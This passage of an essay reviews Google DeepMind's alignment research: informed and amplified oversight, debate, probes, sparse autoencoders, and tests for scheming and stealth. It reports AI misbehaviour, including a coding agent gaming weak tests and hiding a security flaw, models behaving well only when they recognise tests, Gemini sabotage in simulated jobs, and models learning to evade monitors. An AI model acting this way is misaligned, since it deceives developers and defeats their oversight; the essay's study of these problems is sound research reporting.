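| The city planner deceives people for their own good | Fails | Fails: it puts its own plan ahead of what people want | Fails on most views, because it deceives people |

The verdict on the planner under value alignment is the least certain, partly because the paper gives conflicting accounts of what the system believes. In the story, it believes that people would agree with the plan "if they knew better", but in the list of possible causes, it knows that they would object even with all the relevant information. Only on the first account could the planner claim to be serving people's informed preferences, and someone who cares only about results might then forgive the lies if the city turned out well.

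The planner fails DeepMind's standard either way, because it is faking polls and knows its developers never wanted that. An advantage of a standard based on intent is that an AI can't excuse itself by claiming to know what is good for people.

### An obedient system in the wrong hands

The same feature makes the third case in the table troubling. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that successful alignment creates its own danger. They assume that AGI could become powerful enough to dominate humanity. A misaligned AGI might take over, while an aligned one could enable the people who control it to do so, by force or by manipulating the public into accepting them as leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power. A would-be dictator also needs a fairly well-aligned AI, because one that doesn't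 reliably follow orders is of little use in carrying out a plan.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this dilemma can be escaped, because some approaches to alignment need not make misuse easier, although many current techniques plausibly do. The size of the danger also depends on how many people control such systems and what checks they face, which no definition of alignment can determine.

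Shah said in 2021 that misuse is a different problem. If a terrorist builds an AI to bomb a city and it does so, he told the Future of Life Institute, the result is obviously bad but the AI did what its designer intended. Shah and colleagues build on this by proposing separate remedies for misuse. Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use them, restrict dangerous abilities to vetted users and stop thieves from stealing the model. Training an AI to follow its developer's intent more faithfully should help with refusals, since the developer wants it to refuse harmful requests.

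Shah and colleagues look mostly to new norms and institutions to address structural risks, which develop slowly enough for people to respond. For example, AI systems might gradually take over political and economic responsibilities until humanity has lost control, without any one system disobeying anybody. The paper leaves such problems out of scope because a single developer can do little about them and solving them may require broad political debate.

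Treating these problems separately is reasonable, because a filter that blocks a hacker won't stop an AI from lying to its makers. But none of the four risk areas covers harm that the developer intends, as when the leaders of a company or government build an AI to seize power and it obeys them. Misuse, misalignment and mistakes all involve harm that the developer did not intend, and structural risks are harms that nobody intends.

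Shah and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive, and they do discuss concentrated power. Under misuse, they warn that automation could make a bad actor less dependent on other people's help. Under structural risks, they mention that AI surveillance could help dictatorships last, though this seems an odd category for it, since dictators presumably intend to stay in power. Their proposal to limit how many people can access a model on their own would help against a rogue employee, but much less against the leaders who set the rules. They say technical work is only half of what is needed, and effective governance is the rest. In this case, governance would have to constrain the developer as well as the AI.

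## What research does the target call for, and what has it achieved?

In the 2023 outline, Krakovna and Shah sorted their team's research into "components" for building an aligned model and "enablers" for detecting models with dangerous properties. The components included giving a model better feedback and stopping it from learning a bad goal from good feedback. The enablers included looking for deceptive reasoning inside a model and watching for sudden jumps in ability.

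They named three "particularly big bets". One was a component, scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The other two were enablers: mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal workings, and capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do particular dangerous things.

OpenAI was also working on scalable oversight that built on RLHF. Krakovna and Shah were less confident that such components would work by default, so they relied more on enablers. OpenAI's plan also depended heavily on using AI to do alignment research. The DeepMind team gave this less weight and mostly expected other people to build the tools. In 2025, Shah and colleagues similarly described automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as its primary aim.

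### Informed oversight

The team defines misalignment as coming from reasons inside the AI system, so an overseer could in principle find those reasons. Suppose an overseer knows everything the system "knew" when it produced an output, and always judges correctly whether to endorse the result. The overseer would then know any bad reason behind the output, and would reject every misaligned output. An output the overseer endorses could still be a mistake, because the overseer might miss the same outside facts that the AI did.

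Shah and colleagues call this principle informed oversight. It doesn't depend on the AI being honest. If the AI decides to hide a plan's side effects when asked about them, a fully informed overseer would see that decision, because it is part of the AI's own processing.

The team later renamed scalable oversight "amplified oversight". Research on it has the more modest aim of producing feedback on a single input and output that is as good as a person would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect.

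The 2025 paper describes a coding agent that earns rewards for getting its changes into use. While people still review its work closely, it takes shortcuts, such as writing mediocre tests that its code passes easily. To avoid reinforcing such a shortcut in training, the overseer needs to know, before giving the reward, that a particular change has a hidden flaw and that the agent expected nobody to notice.

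Before the developers give the agent more permissions, they also need to know that its goal is to get its changes accepted rather than to write good code. No single change is likely to reveal this, since both goals lead to similar code under close review. Amplified oversight is meant to address specification gaming, where the feedback itself is wrong. For goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues propose "robust training", which exposes the model to a wider range of situations, including ones chosen to make it fail.

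The overseer's last good opportunity to intervene comes when the agent submits the change with the security hole. An overseer who learns what the hole is for can reject the change. Finding out a day later may be useless, because by then the agent can deploy code without review.

The team has also worked on a method that could make such an agent safer even if the overseer learns none of this. In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), training rewards each step for how useful the overseer expects it to be, not for what it later leads to. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say this removes the incentive for cheating that takes several steps, even if the overseer could never detect it. The coding agent would get no extra reward when its security hole later proved useful. But it would also get no reward for a good plan whose benefits the overseer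 couldn't foresee.

### Why an overseer might fail

An overseer may be unable to tell what the AI knows. Most oversight methods rely on the AI explaining itself, but a model can act on a statistical pattern that has no short description in words. Researchers can instead try to read the model's activations with a probe. Shah and colleagues cite Bürger and colleagues (2024), whose probes were at least 95% accurate on conversations where a model had an incentive to lie.

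Probes of this kind learn from examples that people have labelled, so nobody knows how well they would work on questions too hard for people to answer. Those are the questions on which overseers most need help.

One method, contrast-consistent search, tries to find what a model believes without using labels. It searches the model's activations for a feature that fits the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. But Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that arbitrary features can fit this rule just as well. In their experiments, the probes detected whatever feature was most prominent in the data, which wasn't necessarily the truth. Even a probe that did track truth might be detecting the beliefs of a character that the model was imitating. So probes can sometimes recover what a model knows but doesn't say, though researchers have no reliable way to do this when they don't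 know the answer themselves.

The overseer may also endorse the wrong things. Human raters favour answers they agree with, and tired raters may default to preferring longer ones. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling such biases and correcting for them, but someone has to decide which of a rater's judgments are biases. Their list includes risk aversion, yet a person who prefers the cautious answer may be right. This brings back the question of what people should want, which the DeepMind target was supposed to leave open. Unlimited reflection might not settle it either, since two people could reflect indefinitely and still disagree.

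### Debate between models

The team's favoured form of amplified oversight is debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's answers and a human judge decides who is right. Suppose an AI writes a contract thousands of pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check all of it, but if a second AI points to a few suspicious lines, a person can check those quickly.

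The theory behind this comes from the study of what computers can solve efficiently. The possible arguments about a hard question form an enormous tree, and the judge follows only one path through it. If both debaters play perfectly, each must consider the whole tree when choosing its moves, so the judge benefits from arguments that nobody makes. In the idealised version, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a vast amount of time.

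Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. A dishonest debater could break an easy question into many hard sub-claims, one of which is false, without either side knowing which. Its opponent can then only guess where the flaw is. To address this, the DeepMind team proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of picking one to attack. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is unreasonable, but it can't, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

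The experimental evidence is much thinner. When Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tested debate in 2024, it did significantly better than asking the weak judge directly only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Shah and Farquhar say the oversight team now puts most of its effort into debate experiments, but as of July 2026 the team had not published them.

Google DeepMind has published a related study of people checking facts in AI outputs. Giving the raters evidence that an AI had found helped them a lot. Adding the AI's reasoning and level of confidence could make them trust it too much, which lowered their accuracy. This complicates informed oversight, because giving people more of the AI's information can make their judgments less accurate.

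Some of the best recent quantitative results on debate come from outside DeepMind. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer argue for its answer without a critic.

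Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. (The score is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones.) It made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting errors and the judge did less checking of its own with a critic present. Elasky and colleagues therefore think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks the critic's objections, though five pairings are too few to establish this.

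They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique accounted for nearly all of the effect, although in theory debate gets its power from the back-and-forth. They didn't train the debaters, and rebuttals might matter more with training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

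### Interpretability changes direction

In 2024 DeepMind's interpretability researchers put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a recognisable concept, such as danger or violence, so that an overseer could look up which concepts a model was using.

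In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these features helped detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a forbidden request. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

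An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even when the prompts were unfamiliar. It scored 0.999, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The researchers had expected detectors built from a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts. Detectors with about 20 features fit the training data but did noticeably worse than the probe on those prompts, and a detector with a single feature couldn't even fit the training data.

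The autoencoders did help to find a flaw in the data. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have relied on question marks instead of signs of harm. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could catch such flaws too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features.

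Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing research on sparse autoencoders, though they didn't consider them useless. By December 2025 the change had gone further. Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team he led had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on tasks it could test on existing models.

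The team's account, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become good at recognising them and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its activations associated with awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing only two prompts, without anything close to a full understanding of the model.

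This is impressive, but informed oversight requires much more. The researchers already suspected what the model knew and could write prompts to bring it out. An overseer who doesn't know what to look for would find this harder. Shah and Farquhar say tests able to withstand a deceptive model would be "hugely important" but seem very intractable. One obvious obstacle is that to check a lie detector, researchers need examples where they already know the model was lying.

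### Testing for dangerous abilities

Capability evaluations have produced the clearest results, partly because they address an easier question. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, DeepMind researchers tried to show that a model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming even if it tried. They argued that such harm would require both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a very skilled human, so it is enough to show that the model lacks one of them.

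The researchers ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness on seven models, with 50 attempts at each test. No model passed more than two of the stealth tests or three of the awareness tests. They had decided their argument would hold for any model that passed fewer than 80% of the tests in at least one of the two groups, and all seven were well below that limit.

They admit that such limits are somewhat arbitrary, and for some of the tests the human comparison scores came from only five people. The bigger problem is that the tested models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and the argument covers only those models and their immediate successors. It does not extend to the much stronger systems of late 2026, which need new tests.

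The work has affected company policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its set of rules for managing severe risks, now includes a capability level for stealth and situational awareness. This is a "tracked" level, which covers less severe risks and imposes lighter obligations than the framework's critical levels.

A model that can scheme may never do it, so the team has also begun to test how models behave when nobody tells them to misbehave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gram, a system in which an AI auditor builds simulated coding and research jobs from 17 starting scenarios and watches for sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when the auditor tried to provoke them. Gemini 3 models showed notably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5 models.

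These rates are hard to interpret for real use because Gemini sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which usually made it behave more safely but occasionally less so. Shah and Farquhar describe other tests that use real situations from deployment to reduce this problem. They expect these tests to catch early schemers but not very competent ones.

### Training against the detectors

In 2023 Krakovna and Shah hoped to train models against the team's alignment techniques to see whether the models would learn to deceive them. If they did, the team could show decision-makers the results. In 2025 Shah and colleagues warned that developers may want to avoid using a monitor as a training signal, because the AI could learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

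The two statements are compatible if the 2023 idea applies only to experimental models that nobody deploys. Developers can learn from a model that fools its monitor in the laboratory, but deploying one would be disastrous. They can't fully separate training from monitoring, though, because amplified oversight involves catching bad behaviour and training against it. A judge who penalises every flaw they notice also rewards the flaws they miss, which is how the coding agent learned to take shortcuts. Developers can get independent evidence by keeping some detectors out of training, but if they keep changing the training until those detectors find nothing, they may select a model that the detectors can't catch.

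The issue is especially important for chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. The DeepMind team regards it as one of the best available sources of information about what a model is doing. Critics pointed out that this text often misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar reply that this mostly happens on easy tasks, and that on a hard enough task the model needs the written reasoning to succeed, so the relevant information has to appear there. People may still not be able to understand that reasoning, and training that penalises suspicious reasoning could make it less readable.

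Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say the team studied when training on chain of thought is risky instead of building demonstrations of it going wrong. They present this choice as an example of preferring knowledge to advocacy. It is a noticeable change from 2023, when producing demonstrations for decision-makers was one of the reasons for optimism.

### Priorities in 2026

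One of the team's newer areas is "deep alignment", in which researchers work with the teams that build Gemini to improve the alignment of the models that Google releases. The team had previously avoided this work because it took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think that current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for progress on aligning them to carry over. If AI advances very quickly, a near-future Gemini could be one of those systems.

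In early work, researchers found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, drives Gemini's safety properties. They also studied why simple ways of filtering those examples fail, and tried to instill good principles by training on specially written documents. Giving a model good principles is a broader aim than preventing it from knowingly acting against its developers' intent.

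The other new area is stress testing, in which one group of researchers tries to prove that an assumption in an alignment plan is false, for instance by building a model that gets past a safeguard. Farquhar and Shah say the team created both areas in response to growing AI capabilities and that the details are likely to keep changing. They concede that the team's focus on future systems probably made it late to start some useful work on current ones.

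Google DeepMind's researchers expect to spend a growing share of their time putting research into practice. They think safety will soon depend on the second line of defence, which uses measures such as monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage a misaligned model can do. Much of their research so far has relied on readable chains of thought, so they plan to prepare for models whose reasoning people can't read. They will continue with amplified oversight because they consider alignment "the only potentially scalable approach that we know of".
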